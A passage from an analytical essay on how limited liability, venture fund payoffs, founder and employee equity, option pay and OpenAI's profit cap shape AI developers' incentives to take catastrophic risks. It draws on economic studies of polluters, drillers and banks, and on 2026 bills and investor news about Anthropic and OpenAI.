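However, some of the harm would fall on things no investor owns, such as other people's lives and health. The investor prefers caution only if at least 74% of the uncovered harm falls on the kinds of assets in their portfolio. Falling share prices could add to the investor's losses. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a severe AI accident would probably cause a sharp fall in the value of AI companies generally.

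Diversified investors can restrain a lab only if they influence its strategy, and Anthropic's public shareholders have little say. A founder with most of their wealth in one company has much less to lose elsewhere than an index fund does.

### Evidence from polluters, drillers and banks

Pollution provides the closest test, because the people it harms usually have no contract with the polluter. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional courts had already applied a similarly narrow rule, so Akey and Appel could compare plants where the decision changed the law with plants where it changed little.

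Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground, though they did not produce more. They made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as Shavell's theory predicts. Investors seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% around the court's hearing.

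*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found a similar pattern when Texas moved in the opposite direction and, in 2001, began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Insurers charged more to drillers with bad safety records or few assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large ones hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market.

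Gilje, by contrast, found that oil producers avoided risky wells as they came closer to financial distress. The two findings are compatible because a bank can restrain a driller that takes risks with the bank's money by calling in its loan, but a family whose water the driller might pollute cannot restrain it in this way.

Banking history offers a direct test of making shareholders pay more. Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares to compensate depositors. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, 2021) describes a study that compared nearby state-regulated banks of similar size during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress than those with double liability. They had not borrowed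 more or held less cash beforehand, so they may have made riskier loans or gambled after their first losses.

*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) is less favourable to double liability. It compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks did not. Before the Depression, it found no evidence that double liability made banks hold more cash or capital. This may be because depositors watched a bank less closely when its shareholders had promised to help cover losses. During the Depression, banks without double liability lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months.

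This side effect is less of a worry for AI. Unlike bank depositors, the people whom a catastrophe would injure cannot restrain the company by withdrawing their money, so there is no such check for shareholder liability to weaken.

Who bears the extra liability also matters. Bank managers in the 1920s usually owned a lot of their bank's stock, and Aldunate and co-authors suspect that double liability worked mainly by putting the managers' own money at risk. *For Richer, for Poorer*, by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, supports this with evidence from New England between 1867 and 1880. New marriage laws there limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Those bankers ran banks with more debt, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. If the same holds for AI companies, a rule that exposed founders and executives to losses would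 discourage risk-taking more than one that reached only scattered public shareholders.

Akey and Appel's result deserves the most weight because the court changed who would pay for harm to outsiders. It also suggests that limited liability has a modest effect on ordinary companies. We cannot estimate from studies of pollution or bank failures how much limited liability raises the chance of an AI catastrophe.

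### Proposed remedies

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a catastrophic risk, the developer should pay for that risk. A court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's actual loss, to reflect the catastrophe the same conduct might have caused. Suppose speed also gives the lab a 50% chance of a near miss, an accident small enough for it to survive. Punitive damages of 380 per near miss would cost the owners 190 on average, equal to the uncovered harm, so they would choose caution.

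But if the chance of a near miss were only 10%, the damages would have to be 1,900, which the lab could not pay. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the scheme may not deter disasters that are unlikely to produce near misses. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe, and that companies might decide their money is better spent on lawyers than on safety. Such damages might also violate the constitutional right to due process. Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that relying on lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers.

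Friedman would instead make the other AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each would contribute according to how risky it was, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue. This would not directly affect the owners of the hurrying lab, for whom speed would still be worth 1,140. But if the lab's rivals were rich enough to cover the rest of the harm, its speed would cost them 190 on average. The rivals would gain by paying the lab anything up to 190 to slow down, and the lab would accept anything above 140.

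The scheme relies on rivals being able to monitor the lab and negotiate with it, and Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to make this easier. The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only once the responsible company has nothing left. The scheme also fails if courts rarely hold developers liable. If an accident made all AI shares fall, the rivals would have less money just when they had to pay.

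Trout proposes compulsory government insurance. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk it posed. In the example, a fee of 250 for choosing speed would cover all the expected harm and leave the owners with 950, so they would choose caution. The government would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted.

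The fee is hard to set correctly. If the experts put the chance of harm at 1% instead of 5%, the fee would be 50, and speed would be worth 1,150. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't list all the ways in which frontier AI might cause a disaster, let alone assign them probabilities. Errors matter because, in Shavell's model, compulsory insurance produces the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, but a fully insured company has no reason to take any care if the insurer can't.

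Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors. A developer would pay them a high yearly rate, and they would lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happened. The rate would be lower for developers that did well in independent safety assessments. AI Frontiers estimates that five large labs paying about $10 million a year each could support $350–500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.1% of the harm in the example. The bonds could still publicly signal how dangerous investors thought each developer was. But investors might not want them, because a disaster would probably also lose them money on their AI shares.

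No payment can compensate anyone after a catastrophe that leaves no courts or government, and Trout acknowledges that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risks. A charge that developers pay before such a catastrophe could still deter them, unlike a promise to pay afterward. Trout's fee and punitive damages after a near miss are both charges of this kind.

### Bills and laws by late 2026

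None of these four remedies appears to have become law in the United States by December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that concentrate on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would establish federal oversight of frontier AI. Shavell listed safety regulation among the possible remedies because it can require precautions in advance, regardless of what a company could pay later, but it doesn't make the company pay for the danger that remains.

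Several proposals would make it easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, reported in October, would do so for third parties harmed by AI (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several companies helped develop the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. That could provide more money for victims, but unlike Friedman's scheme, it would not make unrelated rivals pay.

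These proposals address the doubt about whether courts would hold a developer liable, but they would not give the developer more money to pay damages. In the example, even certain liability lowers the value of speed only to 1,140, so the owners still hurry.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead shield developers from liability for some catastrophes, including ones that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The law firm Steptoe (2026) did not include it in its August list of enacted laws. If such a shield covered the lab's accident, speed would be worth the full 1,200 to the lab's owners, unless the accident drove customers away.

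## Venture funds: why a few huge winners matter more than many failures

A venture capital fund can do well even if most of the companies it backs fail, because one or two companies usually produce most of its profit. Broughman and Wansley argue that this leads funds to push founders into riskier strategies than the founders would choose for themselves.

### How a fund and its managers earn

A venture fund pools money from large institutions, such as pension funds and university endowments, and its managers invest the money in start-ups. The managers collect a yearly fee, typically 2% of the sum the institutions have committed. They also keep a share of the fund's profits, typically 20%, called carried interest. If the fund loses money, they get no carried interest, but they don't have to cover any of the loss.

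*Risk Seeking Governance*, by Broughman and Wansley, illustrates how strongly venture returns follow a power law with figures that Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, obtained from one institution that had invested in many funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and the best in the most successful funds returned about 70 times. Those top funds also had more losing investments than other funds.

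Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups. Nineteen fail completely and the other returns $300 million, 60 times its cost. The fund has tripled its $100 million. Ignoring the yearly fees, the managers keep $40 million of the $200 million profit. If they had rescued two of the failures, so that each returned its $5 million, the fund would have made only $10 million more. Their time is better spent making a huge success slightly more likely.

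### A high average or a taste for risk

Broughman and Wansley write that venture capitalists "have no choice but to seek out risk". This could mean that funds accept risk to get a high average return, or that they value the risk itself. Only in the second case would a fund choose a gamble that lowers its average return.

Suppose a start-up can follow a safe plan that doubles its investors' money, or a long shot with a 5% chance of returning 60 times their money and a 95% chance of returning nothing. The long shot returns three times the money on average, so an investor with many such companies prefers it. If the prize were only 30 times the money, the average would be 1.5 times and the same investor would prefer the safe plan. This investor tolerates variance without wanting it, but the two attitudes are easy to confuse in venture capital because a start-up's very high average return usually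 comes from a small chance of an enormous success.

Carried interest can make variance itself valuable to a fund's managers. It pays them a fifth of the fund's value above the money invested, so it works like a call option with that amount as its strike price. Suppose a $20 million fund invests everything in one company. The safe plan leaves the fund with $40 million and pays the managers $4 million. The long shot has a 5% chance of returning 30 times the investment, which would pay the managers $116 million. That pays them $5.8 million on average, more than the safe plan does, although it leaves the fund with an average of only $30 million.

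However, most funds hold many companies, and managers earn carried interest on the fund's total profit, so diversification removes much of the incentive to choose bad gambles. If the same fund split its money among 20 unrelated 30-fold long shots, the managers would earn about $3.4 million on average, less than the $4 million they would earn from 20 safe plans.

Funds also usually have the option to put more money into a start-up in later rounds, or to stop if it does badly. *Volatility and Venture Capital* reports that venture investments do better when volatility rises, mainly because of this option to reinvest. The option benefits the institutions invested in the fund as well as its managers.

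The evidence on whether risky funds earn more can be read in two ways. Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity*, grouped funds by their idiosyncratic risk, which comes from the particular companies they hold rather than the whole market. Every three months, the riskiest fourth of venture funds earned 2.55% more than their exposure to the market would predict, while the least risky fourth earned 1.6% less.

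Broughman and Wansley take this correlation as a sign that funds profit by seeking risk. Ewens and colleagues instead attribute it to fund managers' dislike of risk. Managers have much of their own wealth tied up in a handful of companies, so they will back an unusually risky start-up only at a low price, which also benefits the institutions in the fund. On this account, managers turn down some ventures that their diversified investors would want them to back. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right, or whether managers push a company to take more risk after they have invested.

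### The bargain with founders

In Broughman and Wansley's theory, venture funds and founders disagree about how much risk to take. A fund can withstand 19 failures, but a founder has only one company and may prefer a modest success to a small chance of a huge one. The fund can't require the risky strategy by contract, because nobody can describe a start-up's strategy precisely enough in advance for a court to enforce it.

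The fund therefore offers the founder an unwritten deal. The founder pursues fast, risky growth, and in return the fund leaves the founder in charge and helps them sell some shares before the company is sold or listed. If the company fails, the fund arranges a soft landing, such as a new job or a buyer who will hire the team. Founders can trust these promises because a fund that broke them would find it harder to attract other founders. Employees, other shareholders and the public bear some of the extra risk without having agreed to it.

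The strategies Broughman and Wansley describe include expanding while every sale loses money and selling a product that may be illegal in the hope that the law will change. Uber and Airbnb succeeded with the second strategy, but Aereo, which let people watch broadcast television online, went bankrupt within months of losing in the Supreme Court.

The strategy most relevant to AI safety is "blitzscaling", or growing very fast even if that is wasteful. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture investor, coined the term. He advises founders to "let fires burn", that is, to neglect long-term risks until these threaten the company's survival. PayPal, where Hoffman was an executive, put off dealing with illegal transactions while it was still small. An AI developer that followed this advice would postpone work on dangers that did not yet threaten its own survival.

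Funds give most of their advice in private, so there is little direct evidence that they demand such strategies. One exception is Zenefits, an insurance start-up whose chief executive planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014. A board member from Andreessen Horowitz said the target should be five times higher. Zenefits also let staff sell insurance without licences until regulators investigated. Broughman and Wansley rely mostly on investors' public statements and on patterns common to many start-ups.

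### The two-round example

To show how the bargain could work, Broughman and Wansley imagine a start-up that needs $10 million in each of two rounds. Its founder chooses a strategy after the first round. The company's luck in each round determines which of four equally likely outcomes occurs.

| Luck in the first and second rounds | Safe strategy ($ million) | Risky strategy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
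| Bad, bad | 12 | 0 |
| Bad, good | 25 | 50 |
| Good, bad | 20 | 0 |
| Good, good | 75 | 150 |
| Average | 33 | 50 |

The founder's satisfaction rises with the square root of the payout, so $100 million is only twice as good as $25 million. Competing funds set terms that let them just break even on average.

If the fund buys common stock, the founder's shares pay $13 million on average under the safe strategy and about $22.6 million under the risky one. But the safe strategy's uncertain payout is worth as much to the founder as a guaranteed $10.7 million, while the risky one's is worth only as much as a guaranteed $10.1 million. The founder therefore chooses the safe strategy, although the risky one makes the company worth $17 million more on average.

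Now suppose the fund buys participating preferred stock, which lets it take back its $20 million first and then share in the rest. As in the earlier example, the founder's common stock then works like a call option, with a strike price of $20 million. Under the safe strategy, the founder gets nothing if the company is worth $12 million or $20 million, and only a share of the remaining $5 million if it is worth $25 million. The risky strategy already paid the founder nothing in its two bad cases, so the preference reduces the founder's payoff less under that strategy and makes it the better choice for the founder.

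The founder must also choose between two kinds of fund. A monitoring fund can replace the founder after a bad first round, which raises the company's value by 10%. A founder-friendly fund leaves the founder in charge, which the founder values at $2 million. After a good first round, it may also offer the founder $2 million for about 3% of the company.

| Type of fund | Founder's average payout ($ million) | Value to the founder, counting risk and control ($ million) |
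|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 31.25 | 14.70 |
| Founder-friendly | 30 | 14.74 |
| Founder-friendly, with early cash | 30 | 17.20 |

The early cash costs the fund nothing on average, because the fund pays a fair price for its shares. The cash is worth almost $2.5 million to the founder, because it guarantees the founder some money if the second round goes badly. A founder-friendly fund can therefore win the deal even though monitoring would make the company more valuable.

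The example shows that the bargain is possible, but not how common it is. Broughman and Wansley chose the numbers to make the first two offers nearly equal. They also assumed that the risky strategy had the higher average payoff, so any diversified investor would want it, even one with no preference for variance.

The result also depends on the kind of preferred stock. Participating preferred has become less common since 2008. Under the alternative, convertible preferred, the fund takes either its money back or its percentage. In the earlier example, a fund invests 40 for a 40% stake. If the company is certain to be worth 100, the founders get 60. If it is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, they get 10 or 90, an average of 50. Convertible preferred can thus discourage founders from gambling when the company's value is near the point at which the fund would convert. Broughman and Wansley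 think this rarely matters, because most founders receive nothing when their company is sold, and because a huge success pays them about the same under either contract.

### The older view of investors as monitors

William Sahlman in 1990 and Ronald Gilson in 2003 set out the traditional explanation of venture contracts, in which funds restrain founders. They too noticed that founders' stock resembles an option, but they worried that it would make founders take too many risks. In their account, the fund prevents this by holding board seats and investing in stages, and it replaces the founder if necessary.

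Venture funds replace founders and control boards less often than they used to. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders who ran their companies had been replaced within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had brought in an outside chief executive within four years. Investors controlled 37.3% of start-up boards after the first major funding round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017.

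These figures count against the older view, but they don't show that funds get risk-taking in return. Funds may simply be competing harder for the best companies. Cheap cloud computing has also made it practical to make small investments in many start-ups without supervising them closely. And a founder whom investors can't dismiss is free to avoid risks as well as take them. To test the theory properly, we would need to know whether founders who took more risk were more likely to receive early cash or a soft landing.

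### Early and late investors in AI developers

Some of Anthropic's backers have made the kind of gain that a venture fund depends on. Before the listing, 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026) valued Menlo Ventures' stake at about 21 times its cost. At least three other venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

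More than 20 venture funds turned Anthropic down, and its first money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that Spark Capital, a venture firm, eventually led a funding round in 2023. Pressure from venture funds therefore can't explain why the founders started an AI company or why its first backers funded it.

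Later investors could still make large gains. Notable Capital invested in March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, and has made about 15 times its money on paper (Faisal, 2026, *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*). But the last private round before the listing raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*). For investors in that round to make 30 times their money, Anthropic would have to be worth about $29 trillion, close to the yearly output of the United States. They can hope to make a few times their money but could still lose all of it.

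Success has also changed the incentives of the early funds' managers. Notable put about 10% of the American part of its fund into Anthropic, and that stake alone is now worth about one and a half times the total that part planned to invest. This is far above the strike price, the threshold beyond which the managers earn carried interest. Even if every other investment failed, Anthropic would have to lose a third of its value before the managers stopped sharing in further losses. Until then, they gain or lose a fifth of any change in value, like ordinary shareholders with a small stake.

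Single-company vehicles are a possible exception. In 2024 Menlo created a $750 million vehicle to invest in Anthropic, and Thrive Capital created a similar one for OpenAI. If the managers of such a vehicle earn carried interest, no other holdings dilute their incentive to gamble. The incentive is strongest when the company is worth about what the vehicle paid, so it would be weak for Menlo's vehicle today but strong for one that bought OpenAI shares near their current price.

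Liquidation preferences probably have little effect on the founders of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Even if every dollar had carried a full preference, the preferences would equal about 13% of Anthropic's value in May and 14% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking. Founders' stock was worth far more than zero at both companies, so the preferences would matter only after a collapse in value. Anthropic's preferred stock would also normally have converted into common stock when the company listed, ending the preference.

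### Technology companies and state funds

Much of the money in frontier AI doesn't come from venture funds. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing and Google owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Together they had invested about $51 billion and had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. Some of Amazon's convertible notes have done as well as a venture fund's best investment. They convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, while the public paid $83 (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026).

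These companies also earn money from Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing power it uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also keep a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Those sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

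An investor in this position wants Anthropic to grow and keep paying its bills, but not necessarily to gamble. Some of the contracts reflect this. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Such terms could still encourage haste, since a company with a revenue target has a reason to release its next model sooner.

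Amazon and Google also sell their own AI models, so they would lose some business if Anthropic won the whole market. Like other diversified shareholders, they have a reason for caution, because a catastrophe would damage the rest of what they own.

Anthropic has also raised money from state investors, including Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds and GIC, which manages money for Singapore. Governments may want access to the technology or influence over the industry as well as a financial return, so the theory of the power-law fund is of little use in predicting how much risk they would like.

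### Investors who own several rivals

Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors because of the conflict of interest. By February 2026, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both investors in OpenAI, were expected to join Anthropic's latest funding round (Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026)). *Wired* later found about 90 investors that had invested in both companies. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, according to NDTV. By September the count was at least 95, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, although some had bought their shares from employees or earlier investors.

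Owning shares in rival labs changes which gambles an investor should want. Suppose a lab could take 200 units of value from its rival by rushing out a model, but would waste 50 doing so. Shareholders who own only that lab gain 150 between them. Someone who owns 1% of both labs gains 1.5 on one and loses 2 on the other, so they would rather the lab didn't rush. An investor in both also has less reason to care which one comes first.

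Shared investors would still support a risky strategy that increased the combined value of the two labs. The counts don't show how much each investor has invested in each company, and a fund with 20 times as much in OpenAI as in Anthropic would care very much which one won.

### How much power investors have

Broughman and Wansley's theory depends on investors being able to influence strategy. When Facebook went public, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of its stock and had a partner on the board. Benchmark held a similar position at Uber. Menlo and Lightspeed, another venture firm, each held only about 1.6% of Anthropic, based on the stakes of about $25 billion and the company value of $1.6 trillion that Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

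Amazon and Google own far more, but their shares are non-voting. As Zinner explains, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' special share is enough to decide the other three. The other shareholders therefore could not elect a director against the founders' wishes, even if they all voted together.

This looks like the control a founder-friendly fund would offer in exchange for risk-taking, but founders who wanted to protect a safety mission from investors would ask for much the same control. The trust's majority fits the second explanation better because it limits the founders' power as well as the investors'.

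Investors can have influence without votes. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, although Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. Funds also influence the industry by choosing whom to finance. If they back only founders who promise enormous growth, cautious founders may never build a large AI company, even if no investor tells a founder what to do.

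Broughman and Wansley point out that a fund without a board majority can still threaten not to invest in the next round. This threat gives investors more influence over a company that needs money. It is weak for now at Anthropic, which expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and stronger at OpenAI, which still depends on new money. OpenAI's investors could use it to demand faster growth or lower spending. Those who bought at a high price have more to lose from a failed gamble than the early backers did.

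## Founders, employees and caps on returns

An AI developer's founders and senior staff decide what it builds and how long it tests each model. Many of them hold shares or options, so they may gain from risk as investors do. But they tend to have most of their wealth in that one company, which gives them a reason to be careful.

### Why options can make a manager cautious

Suppose a manager has $2 million in savings and 1 million options to buy the company's shares at $100 each. A cautious plan will certainly bring the share price to $150. A bold plan is equally likely to bring it to $250 or $70, for an average of $160. A diversified shareholder prefers the bold plan.

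Judged by average payoff alone, the options give the manager an even stronger reason to agree, because they pay $50 million under the cautious plan and an average of $75 million under the bold one. But suppose the manager's satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, like the founder's in Broughman and Wansley's example. The bold plan leaves the manager with either $152 million or $2 million, a gamble worth only as much to them as a guaranteed $47.2 million. The cautious plan leaves them with $52 million, so they turn the gamble down.

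A manager with only 200,000 of the same options would accept the bold plan. They would have $12 million under the cautious plan and either $32 million or $2 million under the bold one, a gamble they value the same as a guaranteed $12.5 million.

Shue and Townsend explain in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017) that options have a convexity effect, which rewards risk, and a magnification effect, which ties more of the manager's wealth to the share price and can make a risk-averse manager want less risk. The economist Stephen Ross analysed this conflict in 2004. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

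The strike price also affects the manager's incentive to take risks. If it were $150, the cautious plan would make the options worthless, so the manager would lose nothing by choosing the bold one. Companies usually set the strike at the share price on the day they grant the options, so new options encourage risk more than old ones that have already gained a lot of value.

Hall and Murphy (2003) point out that options cost a company much more than they are worth to risk-averse employees with little other wealth. Billings (2019) notes in *Can employee stock options contribute to less risktaking* that in several theoretical models managers become more cautious as they accumulate options, but that few researchers have tested this.

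### What happened when option pay changed

A company that wants to take more risk may also grant more options, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that options cause risk-taking. Shue and Townsend avoided this problem by using the timing of option grants to American chief executives between 1992 and 2010. Some companies fixed the value of an executive's yearly grant for a cycle of about two years and then raised it. They used the length of the previous cycle to predict when each new one would begin, so that a company couldn't affect the result by renegotiating early.

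They also compared these executives with others who received a fixed number of options each year. When share prices across an industry rose, fixed-number grants became more valuable but fixed-value grants did not.

Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8–4.2%, for example from 29% a year to about 30%. Nearly half of the increase came from extra borrowing. The estimated effects on investment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An AI executive who responded to options by having the company borrow more would make its shares riskier without making its models more dangerous.

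The effect was three to five times larger when the new grant was large relative to the options the executive already held. We would expect this if a big existing stake makes people cautious.

Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, studied a 2005 change in accounting rules. Until then, American companies could grant options at the current share price without reporting any expense. Once they had to report the options' fair value, the proportion of chief executives' pay that came from options fell by about 17 percentage points. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that the companies then took less risk. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most, which suggests that many had used options because they looked cheap.

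Shue and Townsend studied extra options granted on top of an executive's other pay, while Hayes and colleagues studied companies that replaced options with bonuses, restricted stock and long-term awards after an accounting change. Because executives' pay still depended on the share price about as much as before, the accounting change is in principle a better test of convexity alone. But Shue and Townsend object that many of the replacement awards paid out only above a performance target, which makes them convex too. The accounting change also applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

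Later work on the same rule has tried to fix the second problem. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, compared companies that had relied heavily on options with those that had not. They measured risk by the mix of businesses each company owned rather than by share prices, which also move for reasons managers can't control. The heavy users reduced their risk by about 8% relative to the others, mainly by closing riskier lines of business and opening safer ones with worse growth prospects. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* found that oil and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more against price swings after the change.

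On balance, the evidence suggests that options make executives take somewhat more risk. But the studies mostly cover moderate changes in pay at established companies. Shue and Townsend warn that very large grants to undiversified executives may reduce risk-taking, and the founders of AI companies fit that description better than most executives.

### What founders and employees hold

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so and still keep the special share that gives them a majority of votes on most matters. Their control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds the share. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

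Less is known about employees' holdings. Some investors bought their shares from employees or earlier backers, so at least some staff have probably sold part of their stake. Anthropic's listing also allows its staff to eventually sell shares on a public market.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no equity in the company. He told *Vanity Fair* that the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). In September 2026 he said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). But OpenAI later struggled to raise money at the price it wanted, so it may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

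Altman can still gain financially from OpenAI's decisions. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had a stake, including Reddit and the fusion energy company Helion, which Altman chaired at the time. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock market listing has drawn more attention to these possible conflicts.

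### Giving shares away or selling them

Giving away shares can increase the incentive to gamble. The table shows what happens if the manager with 1 million options gives away 800,000 of them or sells that number for $50 each. It assumes that the manager gets no satisfaction from what the gift achieves.

| | Wealth under cautious plan ($ million) | Wealth under bold plan ($ million) | Guaranteed sum worth as much as bold plan ($ million) |
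|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the options | 52 | 152 or 2 | 47.2 |
| Gives away 80% | 12 | 32 or 2 | 12.5 |
| Sells 80% | 52 | 72 or 42 | 56.0 |

The manager rejects the bold plan if they keep all their options, but accepts it after giving away or selling some. The remaining options are as convex as before, but the manager has less at stake. Employee share sales can therefore encourage risk-taking in the same way as the early cash that venture funds offer founders.

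A founder who cares about what giving their wealth away will achieve may take large risks for another reason. A second $10 billion adds little to a rich person's comfort, but it might do almost as much good as the first if given to charity. Such a donor may care mainly about the average amount they can give, as a diversified shareholder cares about the average return.

A pledge to donate wealth reduces how much founders personally gain from their company's growth. Suppose releasing a model early would add $1 billion to a founder's stake but endanger the public. A founder who has pledged 80% would keep $200 million of that gain. This may make it easier to put safety first, unless the founder believes that the donated $800 million would do more good than the early release would do harm.

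If the founders do give most of their shares away, they will control a company whose profits and losses go mainly to other people. They will then have less financial reason either to take risks or to avoid them. Their beliefs and ambitions will matter more, as will the interest in survival that they share with everyone else.

Removing the financial interests of the people in charge also doesn't protect them from pressure. Weiss imagines a product that would benefit society by 5 units as it stands, or by 15 with an added safety feature. An investor threatens to stop all funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately. Even a director who cares only about society will give in, because society would get 5 units from the release and nothing if the company closed. Society therefore loses the 10 units that the safety feature would have added.

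### Paying risk assessors in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes a narrower reform. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people responsible for warning of danger could lose a lot of money by doing so. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict of interest.

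The conflict arises even without convex payoffs. Suppose an assessor owns $10 million of ordinary shares, whose value rises and falls linearly with the company's. A warning that delayed a model and reduced the share price by 10% would cost the assessor $1 million. Options would usually lose a larger percentage of their value.

Paying assessors in cash wouldn't help much if they kept shares from earlier years or bought new ones. They might also fear losing their jobs, or their friendships with colleagues who would lose money if they raised a warning. An assessor's warning matters only if the people who receive it act on it, and those people may still own a lot of equity.

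But the reform would be cheap, and it avoids a weakness that Weiss finds in handing control to outsiders. Outside directors with no financial interest have less reason to ignore a danger, but they usually understand the technology less well than the founders, so they may miss the danger or block something harmless. Assessors who work inside the company and earn only cash could be well informed and have less of a conflict of interest.

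### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried to change the payoff by capping investors' returns. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money from investors and give employees equity. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times their money. Later investors had lower caps, and Microsoft's was 20 times its first $1 billion, according to press reports. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit "for the benefit of humanity".

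According to Weiss, OpenAI's cap on returns was meant both to share the wealth if the company became enormously valuable and to encourage investors and employees to balance commercial success with safety instead of trying only to maximise profit.

A cap on returns can discourage gambling. In the earlier venture capital example, investors prefer a long shot, with a 5% chance of returning 60 times their money, over a safe plan that doubles it. A cap of 20 times lowers the long shot's average return from three times their money to one, so they prefer the safe plan. A cap of 100 times makes no difference because the long shot never returns that much.

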